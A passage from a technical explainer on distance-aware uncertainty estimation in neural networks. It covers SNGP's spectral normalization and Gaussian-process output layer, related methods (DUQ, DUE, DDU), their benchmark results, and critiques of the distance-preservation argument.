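2. Rearranging gives $x - x' = (b(x) - b(x')) - (r(x) - r(x'))$.
3. The length of a difference is at most the sum of the two lengths, so $\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert b(x) - b(x') \rVert + a\lVert x - x' \rVert$.
4. Moving the last term to the left gives $(1-a)\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert b(x) - b(x') \rVert$.

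The learned part can cancel at most a fraction $a$ of any difference, so at least a fraction $1 - a$ remains. Applying the same rule about lengths to step 1 shows that the block stretches distances by at most a factor of $1 + a$.

For a stack of $n$ blocks the factors multiply:

$$(1-a)^n \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le (1+a)^n \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

With 12 blocks and $a = 0.1$, distances shrink to no less than 0.28 times their original size and grow to no more than 3.1 times. With $a = 0.5$, the limits are 0.00024 and 130. At $a = 1$, the lower bound is zero, because a block with $r(x) = -x$ maps every input to zero.

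The earlier toy problem, in which only $x_1$ matters to the label, shows how much the guarantee preserves. A block can remove $x_2$ completely only if $a = 1$. With $a = 0.9$, it can subtract at most nine tenths of $x_2$, so even if three blocks each subtract that much, the network keeps $0.001 \times x_2$. This is the faint trace that Mahalanobis distance detected earlier when Euclidean distance missed it.

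The proof also assumes that the network consists entirely of residual blocks and that its features have as many dimensions as its inputs. Real image networks compress their inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore argued in 2022 that strict preservation is impossible in practice and probably undesirable, and recommended approximate preservation instead.

### How SNGP works

SNGP changes an ordinary residual network by limiting the hidden weights during training and replacing the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

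#### Limiting the weights

If a block's learned part is a single layer $\sigma(Wx + b)$ and the activation function $\sigma$ never increases distances, the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the spectral norm of $W$. The spectral norm is the largest singular value of $W$, which is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Keeping it below 1 keeps the Lipschitz constant below 1, which satisfies the proof's condition.

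Computing the spectral norm of $W$ exactly at every training step would be slow, so SNGP estimates it by power iteration. This multiplies a vector by $W$ and then by its transpose, which enlarges the component along the most stretched direction more than the rest. Suppose $W$ stretches one axis by 3 and leaves the other unchanged. A vector pointing equally along both gives an estimate of 2.24. After one round it points nine times as far along the first axis, and the estimate is 2.98. One round per training step is enough, since the weights change little between steps and the next round can start from the last vector.

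If the estimate $\hat\lambda$ exceeds a chosen bound $c$, SNGP multiplies the whole matrix by $c/\hat\lambda$. Otherwise it leaves the matrix unchanged.

The theory requires $c$ to be below 1, and Liu and colleagues used 0.95 in their language model, but they used 6 in their image network. Tighter bounds harmed the accuracy of convolutional layers, probably because the method controls their true spectral norm only roughly and because other components, such as batch normalization, rescale it. Liu and colleagues recommend the smallest value that preserves accuracy. The proof does not guarantee a lower bound at $c = 6$, and they acknowledge that some other mechanism may be at work.

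#### The Gaussian process layer

An exact Gaussian process on CIFAR-10 would have to invert a matrix with 50,000 rows and columns, one for each training image. SNGP avoids this with random Fourier features, a fixed set of $D$ cosine functions of the network's features:

$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos\bigl(W_L h(x) + b_L\bigr)$$

The entries of $W_L$ come from a standard Gaussian and those of $b_L$ from a uniform distribution between 0 and $2\pi$. Neither changes during training. Liu and colleagues mostly used $D = 1024$.

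The product of the cosine features, $\phi(x)^\top \phi(x')$, approximates the kernel. Multiplying two cosines gives one term that depends on $h(x) - h(x')$ and another that depends on $h(x) + h(x')$ and the random offset. The offsets make the second term average to about zero. The first averages to $\exp(-\lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert^2/2)$, the required kernel. With 1,024 cosines, the error is typically a few hundredths.

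The logit for class $k$ is then $\phi(x)^\top \beta_k$, where $\beta_k$ is a vector of trainable weights. This is a linear layer on top of cosine features with frozen parameters, and it is trained together with the rest of the network by gradient descent on the usual loss.

In the implementation, layer normalization first removes each feature vector's average value and overall scale. The Gaussian process therefore receives the same input for vectors that differ only in length.

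#### Covariance and variance

The remaining step is to work out how uncertain the weights $\beta_k$ are. SNGP uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the distribution of plausible weights with a Gaussian centred on the trained ones. Its width depends on how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away. The inverse covariance is

$$\Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_i p_{ik}(1 - p_{ik})\,\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top$$

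where $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives class $k$ for training image $i$. Each image reduces the uncertainty along its own vector of cosines. Images on which the model is torn count for more, with a weight of 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. One pass through the training data in the final epoch is enough to add up the terms, and the matrix to invert has only 1,024 rows.

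At test time the network processes the input once and computes a mean and a variance for each logit:

$$m_k(x) = \phi(x)^\top \beta_k, \qquad \operatorname{var}_k(x) = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma_k\, \phi(x)$$

Far from the training data, the kernel between the new input and every training input approaches zero. The training data then provide no information about the logit, so its mean returns to zero and its variance rises to the maximum. When all the logits are zero, the probabilities are uniform, as the minimax solution requires. Because cosines repeat, the approximation adds some ripples that an exact Gaussian process would not have.

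The variance also softens the predicted probabilities. In 2020 Liu and colleagues averaged the softmax over ten random draws of the logits. In 2022 they instead divided the logits by $\sqrt{1 + (\pi/8)\operatorname{var}(x)}$, which requires no sampling. With this formula, logits of (4, 0, 0) give the first class a probability of 0.96 when the variance is zero and 0.48 when it is 100.

### What the original experiments found

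Liu and colleagues first tested SNGP on two-dimensional toy data, where one can plot the uncertainty at every point. One test used two interlocking crescents of points, with a separate cluster that the network never saw in training. A Gaussian process applied directly to the points was uncertain everywhere except near the training data. Ensembles of ordinary networks were uncertain only along the decision boundary and labelled the unseen cluster confidently. Adding a Gaussian process layer without limiting the weights helped only partly, and the uncertainty still followed the boundary. Full SNGP, with 12 residual layers, produced uncertainty close to that of the direct Gaussian process.

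The image experiments used a large residual network trained on CIFAR-10 or its hundred-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. The novel images came from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, or from the CIFAR dataset not used for training. The measure was AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged inputs that are novel and recall is the share of novel inputs that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. The chance level depends on the proportion of novel inputs in the test, so AUPR is not comparable with AUROC.

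| Network | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |
| DUQ | 0.973 | 0.854 | 0.878 | 0.732 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |

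These were strong results for 2020. SNGP beat an ensemble of ten networks in all four comparisons. It took 6.25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 38.1 for the ensemble and 3.91 for the standard network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.9%, close to the standard network's 96.0%.

The rise from 0.781 to 0.990 is the most striking result but the least informative about the theory. Either component alone produced nearly all of the rise, and so did MC dropout (0.971), which averages several predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. Since such different changes produced almost the same improvement, the most likely explanation is that the baseline was unusually weak.

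The results from networks trained on CIFAR-100 give better support. Neither component helped on its own, but the two together raised AUPR by 0.041 and 0.056, as one would expect if both conditions were necessary.

The evidence for preserving input distances did not hold up well when Liu and colleagues reran their comparison for their 2022 paper. Using the maximum softmax probability to detect images of house numbers, they measured an AUROC of 0.946 for the standard CIFAR-10 network, 0.964 with only the Gaussian process layer added, and 0.960 for full SNGP.

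How the experiments scored novelty also matters. In 2020 they used the Dempster-Shafer score:

$$u(x) = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

where $f_k(x)$ are the logits. The sum also appears in the energy score, and $u$ rises whenever the energy does, so the two scores rank inputs identically if they use the same logits. What SNGP adds is a network whose logits should shrink towards zero far from the data.

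#### Questions a chatbot cannot answer

Liu and colleagues also tested SNGP on text, using CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise 150 kinds of request from 150 example sentences each, then checked whether it could pick out 1,500 requests that fitted none of those kinds.

SNGP raised AUROC from ordinary BERT's 0.897 to 0.969, and AUPR from 0.757 to 0.880. Adding only the Gaussian process layer raised AUROC to 0.941 and AUPR to 0.831. Adding only spectral normalization raised AUROC to 0.922 but lowered AUPR to 0.733.

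These results provide little evidence about distance preservation throughout a network, because the paper normalized only one layer near the output. The paper's reasoning was that BERT's pretraining already preserved distances well enough and that further limits might do harm.

A test on bacterial DNA, added in 2022, came closer to real novelty. A network learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria and was then tested on 60 others that scientists discovered later. Both components helped about equally, but AUROC rose only from 0.640 to 0.672, so the network still missed much of the novelty.

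### DUQ, DUE and DDU

Three related methods combine a constraint on the feature extractor with a different way of measuring uncertainty.

| Method | Constraint on $h$ | Output layer | Source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | Spectral normalization | Gaussian process with random cosines | Variance and softened probabilities |
| DUQ | Two-sided gradient penalty | One centroid per class | Distance to the nearest centroid |
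| DUE | Spectral normalization | Gaussian process with inducing points | Gaussian process predictions |
| DDU | Spectral normalization | Ordinary softmax | Density of the features |

#### DUQ

DUQ came slightly before SNGP. For each class $c$ it multiplies the features by a learned matrix $W_c$ and compares the result with the class centroid $e_c$, a vector of length $n$:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c h(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

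The predicted class is the one with the highest $K_c$, and a low maximum means high uncertainty. During training, each centroid is a moving average of its class's features, which keeps it stable.

To make the network respond to changes in its input, van Amersfoort and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\left(\Bigl\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x) \Bigr\rVert^2 - 1\right)^2$$

The gradient measures how fast the summed kernel values change as the input changes. The penalty is two-sided, meaning it grows when the gradient is too large or too small. A one-sided penalty, which grows only when the gradient is too large, would allow a constant function. On the two crescents, it gave much worse uncertainty estimates.

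The authors call their explanation of the two-sided penalty speculative. The sum has a single gradient at each input. The penalty controls the length of that gradient but not how the network responds to input changes at right angles to it. In the toy problem, a network could satisfy the penalty by responding to $x_1$ while ignoring $x_2$.

Liu and colleagues also raise the practical objection that forcing the gradient of a residual block towards length 1 can push the block's learned part towards zero, so that the block just copies its input. They also found DUQ's centroids hard to train with many classes, and in their 2022 comparisons they replaced the centroids with a Gaussian process layer.

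#### DUE

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* argued for constraining the feature extractor and introduced deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE). DUE keeps spectral normalization but approximates the Gaussian process differently. It summarises the training data with a small set of learned locations in feature space, called inducing points, so the matrix to invert has one row per inducing point.

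The approximation can affect predictions far from the data. In 2022, Liu and colleagues compared both approximations with an exact Gaussian process on a one-dimensional regression. Away from the training points, the exact version's mean returned to zero, and the random-cosine version's mean did too, apart from ripples. The inducing-point version's predictions depended on where the inducing points lay. Liu and colleagues note that newer versions may fix this, and they do not claim that their own approximation is better overall.

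#### DDU

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) applies the feature-density method of Mukhoti and colleagues to a residual network with spectral normalization and an ordinary softmax layer.

When networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect images of house numbers as novel, DDU reached an average AUROC of 0.979 over 25 runs, compared with 0.940 for SNGP, 0.937 for DUQ and 0.944 for ordinary softmax entropy. When the novel images came from CIFAR-100, DDU and SNGP scored nearly the same, at 0.913 and 0.911. These results are good evidence that the output layer can be simpler, but they do not show that spectral normalization caused the improvement, because DDU and the softmax baseline also use different novelty scores.

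DDU also has an advantage over DUQ because it measures ambiguity separately. In DUQ, an ambiguous digit that falls between two centroids can look as uncertain as an input far from every centroid.

Liu and colleagues argued in 2022 that methods such as DUE and DDU require too many computing resources when there are very many classes, as in ImageNet. However, Mukhoti and colleagues report ImageNet results for DDU, so it is at least possible to run DDU at that scale.

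### Use in 2025 and 2026

SNGP remains a standard method for estimating uncertainty with a single network. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), counts it among the strongest such methods and reports that it matches ensembles while using little more computation than one network. The survey also notes that a single network, unlike an ensemble, cannot reveal the disagreement between different solutions that fit the training data equally well.

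*probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, runs SNGP with the original 2020 settings of 1,024 random features, one power iteration per update and a spectral bound of 6. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) also benchmarks SNGP.

Applications of SNGP tend to be specialised. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trains a ResNet-18 on one dataset and finds that SNGP's predictions have higher entropy on other datasets than on familiar images. In particle physics, *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026) adapts a version of SNGP to predict the region in which an accelerator's particles stay on stable paths. The adapted model lets the variance differ between classes, which helps when some are rarer than others.

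Razzaq and Zhao (2026), in *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics*, use SNGP to predict bearing wear from vibrations. They add a loss term that penalises predictions that contradict a physical model of wear. They train on four bearings from one dataset and test on two other datasets without retraining, where a warning about unfamiliar conditions would be useful.

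*Distance-informed Neural Processes* (Venkataramanan and Denzler, 2025) extends distance preservation to networks without residual connections. It penalises a weight matrix when its largest singular value is too high or its smallest is too low. The lower limit serves the same purpose as a residual connection. But a layer with fewer outputs than inputs still loses some input directions, and the penalty covers only those the layer can keep.

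Distance preservation may not be the reason these methods work. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compares uncertainty estimates with the excess risk they should track. The correlation was 0.65 for a variant of SNGP and 0.38 for deep kernel learning, which also places a Gaussian process on learned features but does not normalize the weights. The two methods also have different output layers, so the paper adds spectral normalization to other networks and tests whether any gain comes from preserved distances or only from extra regularization.

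## Where distance preservation falls short

### Pixel distance and meaning

The argument for SNGP assumes a distance between inputs that reflects differences people care about, such as differences in meaning between sentences. But the spectral normalization that Liu and colleagues use controls Euclidean distance, which for two images is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixel values.

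In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, changing a 10 by 10 patch by 0.5 alters 100 pixels and moves the image a distance of √(100 × 0.5²) = 5 from the original. Brightening every pixel by 0.05 alters 10,000 pixels and moves it √(10,000 × 0.05²), which is also 5. The patch could be a tumour on a scan, while the brightening is hardly visible.

A bi-Lipschitz network with constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ must place both altered images at a distance between $5L_1$ and $5L_2$ from the original, but it may place the brightened image farther away than the one with the tumour.

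In 2020 Liu and colleagues argued that the two bounds together usually steer a network towards meaningful distances anyway. However, each bound applies equally to all changes of the same size. The upper bound limits the response to the tumour as much as the response to the brightening, and the lower bound preserves both equally. They later argued, correctly, that a bound on surface distance implies a looser bound on distance in meaning. But this looser bound is weakest for inputs that differ greatly in meaning but little in their pixels, which are probably the hardest novel inputs to catch.

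Preserving distances perfectly would not help either, because the novelty score would then depend on distances between raw images, which can change greatly when a cat moves a few pixels to the left. A useful feature extractor has to distort distances, and the constraint limits how much it distorts them but does not ensure that it distorts the right ones.

### How weak the bound becomes with depth

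If the learned part of each residual block has a Lipschitz constant of at most $a$, then $n$ blocks multiply any distance by something between $(1-a)^n$ and $(1+a)^n$. With $a = 0.9$ and ten blocks, distances may shrink by a factor of up to 10 billion or grow up to about 613-fold.

A simple network reaches both limits. In the toy problem where only $x_1$ matters to the label, suppose every block adds $0.9x_1$ to the first feature and subtracts $0.9x_2$ from the second. After ten blocks, the network has multiplied $x_1$ by 613 and divided $x_2$ by 10 billion. A change in $x_2$ would have to be about six trillion times as large as a change in $x_1$ to move the features equally far. The network still satisfies the theorem, and training tends to push networks in this direction.

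Ordinary computer arithmetic may round away differences this small. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 differ by about 0.0000001. A difference of 5 that shrinks 10-billion-fold becomes 0.0000000005, which rounding erases when a layer adds it to a feature value near 1.

Choosing a smaller $a$ tightens the limits, but Liu and colleagues warn that if the bound is too small, each block outputs nearly a copy of its input, which restricts what the network can learn.

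Networks without residual connections have a similar problem. Venkataramanan and Denzler's method needs activation functions that never go completely flat, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of setting them to zero. If that number is 0.01, a common choice, five layers can shrink a difference by a factor of 10 billion.

These are worst cases, and a trained network may stay far from them. To know that, however, one has to measure the trained network, because the theorem does not rule them out. Razzaq and Zhao nevertheless rely on the depth bounds to argue that their bearing-wear model preserves distances. They also state the condition only for pairs of inputs from the training domain, which would exclude unfamiliar ones. (Limiting the weights does in fact cover all pairs.)

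### Average distance to the training data

The 2020 definition of distance awareness makes uncertainty depend on the average squared distance from an input to the training data. Suppose half the training points are at −10 and half at 10. For a training point at 10, the average is (0² + 20²)/2 = 200. For the midpoint, 0, it is (10² + 10²)/2 = 100. By this measure, the midpoint is closer to the training data than the training points are, even though the nearest training point is 10 away from it.

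This happens with any dataset, because the average squared distance splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 = \lVert x - m \rVert^2 + V$$

Here $m$ is the mean of all the training data and $V$ is their total variance, which is 100 in the example. Since $V$ is the same for every $x$, the definition measures only the distance from $x$ to the overall mean.

The Gaussian process that Liu and colleagues give as their model of distance awareness does not fit this definition, because its variance is not a monotonic function of the average. The variance is close to 0 at the training points, where the average is 200, but close to 1 both at the midpoint, where the average is 100, and at $x = 100$, where the average is 10,100.

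The later version of the definition, without the square, gives the midpoint and the training points the same value, 10. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) instead uses the distance to the nearest training sample, which is 10 for the midpoint and 0 for a training point. This fixes the problem, but a single odd training image can then make everything near it look familiar. The original flaw is in the definition and does not harm SNGP in practice.

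### Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions

The lower bound also assumes that the features have as many dimensions as the input. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that a function with fewer outputs than inputs cannot be bi-Lipschitz, whatever its weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and ResNet-18 has 512 features, so around any image there are at least 2,560 independent directions in which a tiny step leaves the features almost unchanged. SNGP's image network projects its features down to 128 numbers before the Gaussian process, which raises the minimum number of such directions to 2,944.

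Suppose a step of length $\varepsilon$ in one of these directions changes the features by about $\varepsilon^2$. One can take many such steps, recomputing the directions at each new point and never doubling back. A thousand steps of length 0.01 cover a distance of up to 10 and change the features by at most about 0.1. Covering the same distance in 100,000 steps of length 0.0001 changes them by at most about 0.001. Shorter steps reduce the change further, so inputs that lie far apart can have features as close as one likes.

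Liu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They noted in 2020 that a network can roughly preserve distances even when it greatly reduces the number of dimensions. This is possible if the inputs occupy only a small part of pixel space, as photographs do. But a novelty detector also has to handle inputs outside that part.

The second departure from the theorem is the size of the norm bound. The theorem requires the learned part of each block to have a Lipschitz constant below 1, but according to Smith and colleagues, earlier work typically set the bound for each layer between 3 and 6. In a block with two convolutions, a bound of 6 on each allows a constant as high as 36, and a constant of 1 is enough to erase the difference between two inputs.

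Third, the norms are estimates. Power iteration can only underestimate the largest singular value, so the rescaled matrix can exceed the chosen bound. In the earlier example, the true value is 3 and the first estimate is 2.24, so rescaling to a bound of 0.95 leaves an actual norm of 1.27. More iterations fix this for an ordinary matrix, but for convolutional layers, Postels and colleagues report that the popular approximations behave poorly and that exact methods take too much computation.

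### What survives downsampling

Smith and colleagues found another reason for these networks' performance in how the networks treat coarse and fine detail. A downsampling layer amounts to an ordinary layer followed by decimation, which keeps, for example, every second pixel in each direction. Decimation preserves broad areas of light and dark but loses variation too fine for the new grid. If a row of pixels alternates between 1 and −1, keeping every second pixel leaves only 1s, just as if every pixel had been 1.

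The paper calls broad variation low-frequency and fine variation high-frequency. It proves that a residual block preserves at least a fixed share of the low-frequency distance between two images, provided that the block's learned part has a Lipschitz constant below 1 and that low frequencies dominate the difference between the images. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. A convolution multiplies each frequency by a constant, and batch normalization rescales whole channels. Neither moves content from one frequency to another.
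2. A ReLU sets negative values to zero. This spreads content across frequencies, like a blur applied to the spectrum.
3. If the low band contains more of the difference than any other band of the same width, blurring cannot increase the amount in it.
4. The learned part therefore shrinks low-frequency differences, so it cannot cancel them when the block adds it to its input.

A network that halves the resolution twice turns a 32 by 32 image into an 8 by 8 map, and the theorem covers roughly the differences visible in an 8 by 8 thumbnail. A standard ResNet-18 then averages each channel over the whole map to produce its features. If this averaging is treated as another downsampling step, the theorem covers little more than differences in overall brightness and colour.

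This preference for coarse detail can be a problem when the novelty is in fine detail. Suppose the 10 by 10 patch from the earlier example changes in a checkerboard pattern of +0.5 and −0.5. The distance is still 5, but nearly all of it lies in high frequencies, where the theorem gives no protection. The change from brightening the whole image lies entirely in the lowest frequency. A detector for hairline cracks in steel would need to register fine patterns more than brightness.

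Smith and colleagues then tested trained networks on images of clothing. Low frequencies dominated in 86% of inputs but in only 18–54% of intermediate feature maps, so the proof's assumption often failed. Its conclusion held much more often. With norm bounds below 1, the learned part of every block shrank the low-frequency difference between every pair they tested. With a bound of 6, it did so for 92–100% of pairs, depending on the block.

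Without any spectral normalization, the figure was still 86% to 100%. So these networks already preserved most low-frequency differences, and a bound of the size used in practice added little. The pairs also came from the datasets the networks trained on, so the results don't show how the networks would treat novel images.

The paper also searched for failures with an algorithm that starts from a real image, takes small random steps, and removes from each step the component that would change the distance between the new image's features and the original's. It found images that differ substantially from the original, even in their low frequencies, yet have almost the same features. Adding a filter after every block to remove fine detail stopped the low-frequency failures but greatly reduced accuracy. These images come from a targeted search, so they are better evidence of what the guarantee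 covers than of what a camera is likely to record.

### Uncertainty under gradual shifts

Even if a network preserves distances, its uncertainty may not indicate when it is likely to be wrong. Postels and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and corrupting the test images in 15 ways, such as noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity. They also tested segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene, using corrupted photographs from the Cityscapes dataset and images from CARLA, a driving simulator in which they gradually lowered the sun and increased the rain.

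The AUROC here measures how well uncertainty separates wrong predictions from right ones, so it is not a measure of novelty detection.

| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Cityscapes, corrupted | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| MC dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
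| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |

SNGP did better than softmax entropy on the three corrupted datasets. The paper states that it did so consistently, but on CARLA the two were practically equal. The ensemble beat SNGP everywhere, though only slightly on Cityscapes.

DDU uses the same spectral normalization as SNGP but came last in every column. On CARLA it was worse than chance, so the pixels it was more certain about were slightly more likely to be wrong. The constraint on the features therefore cannot by itself explain good uncertainty estimates. However, DDU's feature density is meant to measure novelty, and a snowy image can be novel yet easy to classify. Postels and colleagues found DDU's novelty detection competitive.

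The results of their other test fit the theory less well. If preserving distances improves uncertainty estimates, a stronger constraint should help, at least up to a point. They trained small networks on handwritten digits at several constraint strengths, rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees, and correlated constraint strength with how well uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones. The rank correlation was positive for SNGP (0.61) but negative for DUQ (−0.83) and DDU (−0.43).

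For DUQ, then, a stronger penalty went with worse uncertainty. The signs for DDU and SNGP are harder to interpret, because a smaller norm bound means a stronger constraint and the paper does not make clear whether the correlation is with the size of the bound or the strength of the constraint. Either way, the two methods share a constraint and have opposite signs, so strengthening it cannot have helped both. However, the networks were multilayer perceptrons, which ordinarily have no residual connections, and without those, spectral normalization provides only an upper bound.

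The clearest positive result, a correlation of 0.96, came from a method that adds a decoder, which must reconstruct the input from the features, and doesn't use input distances. Postels and colleagues suspect that Euclidean distance is the problem, because it means little for images.

### Which ingredient does the work

In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) tested the components of the constraint by building each network in three versions: without residual connections, with them, and with both residual connections and spectral normalization. They measured uncertainty in two ways, with DUE's Gaussian process and with NatPN, which estimates the density of the features.

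The full constraint reduced feature collapse, but most of the reduction came from the residual connections. In two-dimensional toy tests, networks with a loose norm bound behaved much like networks with residual connections alone. The bounds that worked best on real data were 4 for DUE and 5 for NatPN, far above the theorem's limit.

The distance-preservation constraint improved novelty detection on simple tasks such as digits and CIFAR-10. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or on microscope images of tissue, and it lowered accuracy on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

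One of those changes was to colour: the researchers trained the networks to classify grey digits, then tested them on coloured versions. Charpentier and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the constraint, which made the networks keep colour in their features even though it had never helped to identify a digit. A detector needs this colour information to flag coloured digits. Keeping a difference that the task doesn't use can therefore improve novelty detection and harm classification in the same network. How much this matters depends on whether the overseer wants coloured digits flagged or classified correctly.

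Charpentier and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct their inputs as well as classify them, but some features irrelevant to the label still collapsed. The method brought small gains on digits but none on CIFAR-100, which fits the finding by Postels and colleagues, whose strong correlation was on digits.

The pretraining data mattered more consistently. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, DUE's average AUROC over five novel datasets was 0.82 after pretraining on CIFAR-100 alone and 0.90 after pretraining on ImageNet. For NatPN's density score, the same change raised the average from 0.77 to 0.89.

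### Tests and assumptions since 2024

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* tested whether spectral normalization preserves distances by comparing distances between inputs with distances between their features, using only the closest quarter of input pairs. Spectral normalization raised the rank correlation between the two sets of distances by 0.15 to 0.35 in all eight methods. Weight decay, included for comparison, left the correlation unchanged.

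So spectral normalization does help preserve distances, at least locally. But better preservation did not improve the uncertainty estimates of MC dropout or of two kinds of ensemble. The correlation between those estimates and the excess risk they should track changed by between 0 and −0.03. These methods measure uncertainty by how much several predictions disagree, not by distance, so the result is only weak evidence against SNGP. It does show that preserving distances better doesn't always improve uncertainty estimates.

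Some recent methods assume the lower bound instead of enforcing it. In *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026) replace the output layer of a pre-trained vision transformer with two layers whose weights are drawn at random from learned distributions. Spectral normalization limits how much these layers can stretch distances. For the lower bound, they assume that pre-training has kept the transformer's features from collapsing.

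The experiments did not test that assumption, because they did not include detection of novel inputs. They covered wrong labels in the training data and noisy or manipulated images at test time, on two medical and two industrial datasets. Under noise, the normalized layers had almost the same accuracy and confidence as identical layers without normalization. The main benefit was that results varied less between datasets and training runs.

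There is also some reason to doubt that transformers preserve large input distances. Charpentier and colleagues tested several networks on images of house numbers with pixel values far outside the normal range. These images are extremely far from any training image, so they should have been the easiest to detect. Two ResNets and an EfficientNet detected them perfectly, but NatPN's density score had a lower, though still good, AUROC of 0.93 with Swin, a vision transformer.

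Zhang, Das and Kumar, in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024), drop the constraint, objecting that spectral normalization ties a method to residual networks and to one choice of distance. They instead describe each input by the cosine similarity between its features and each of a set of learned reference vectors, called prototypes.

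Their practical objections are reasonable, but their theoretical argument is weaker. They cite a theorem that a function with a small Lipschitz constant has outputs close to their average, and conclude that small constants increase feature collapse. But multiplying every feature by 0.1 makes the constant ten times smaller without losing any information. They also call their own representation distance preserving based only on an upper bound, which a constant function would satisfy. Their method still cannot separate inputs with equal features.

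### Networks that discard nothing

Invertible networks keep all the information in their input, which can be reconstructed exactly from their internal representation. According to Postels and colleagues, a residual network is invertible if its learned parts have Lipschitz constants below 1. Two different images then cannot share the same representation, so exact collapse is impossible before the final classification step.

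Normalizing flows use invertible networks to estimate how probable an image is. A flow $f$ converts an image $x$ into a vector $z$ of the same size, which should follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The density of the image is then

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \lvert \det J_f(x) \rvert$$

where $J_f(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$. The determinant accounts for how much $f$ stretches or compresses volume around $x$. Training raises the density of the training images, and low density is supposed to indicate novelty.

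Yet a flow can assign a higher likelihood to images from a different dataset than to the images it trained on. Postels and colleagues cite 2018 work on this weakness. They left invertible networks out of their experiments because invertibility restricts the architecture and often makes training unstable.

Part of the difficulty is that the densest point of a distribution need not be a typical one. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 image, the log density is $-\lVert z \rVert^2/2$ plus a constant. Typical samples have a squared length of about 3,072, so the log density at zero is about 1,536 higher than theirs, even though samples almost never fall near zero. Ignoring the determinant term, a flow that maps a strange image close to zero would assign it a higher likelihood than almost any training image.

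Density also depends on a choice of distance, because it is probability per unit of volume, and for images that volume is measured in pixel units. A flow avoids collapse completely, but it still measures closeness in pixels.

### The case for keeping the constraint

Defenders of distance preservation can accept most of these objections and still want the constraint. If the norms are below 1 and the network does not reduce dimensions, two different inputs cannot have identical features. This rules out the one case in which no feature score could work. When a network only shrinks a difference, a better score may recover it.

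They can also point to the 2020 experiments with CIFAR-100, in which adding spectral normalization to the Gaussian process layer improved novelty detection on both test sets. It also improved calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where Liu and colleagues measured an error of 0.153 for the standard network, 0.175 with only the Gaussian process layer and 0.090 for SNGP. (Postels and colleagues are therefore wrong that this paper tested calibration only on familiar data.) The improvement in calibration is large, and a practitioner may care more about it than about whether the theorem explains it.

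The results are a good reason to try SNGP, but weaker evidence for the theory, because the image network's norm bound of 6 is outside the range the theorem covers.

The promise that features will never be exactly equal is also easy to obtain by other means. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) offers a version of its method that appends the raw input to the features, so that $\phi(x) = [f(x), x]$. The squared distance between two such vectors is

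$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert^2 = \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert^2 + \lVert x - x' \rVert^2$$

This is never smaller than the squared distance between the inputs, for any $f$, so the lower bound holds with a constant of 1, without residual connections or any limit on the weights. But if $f$ has discarded what distinguishes a dog from a cat, only the pixels remain to separate them, and a dog on the same sofa as a training cat may be closer to that cat in pixel distance than most other cats are.

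## Novelty that reaches the features but is discounted by the score

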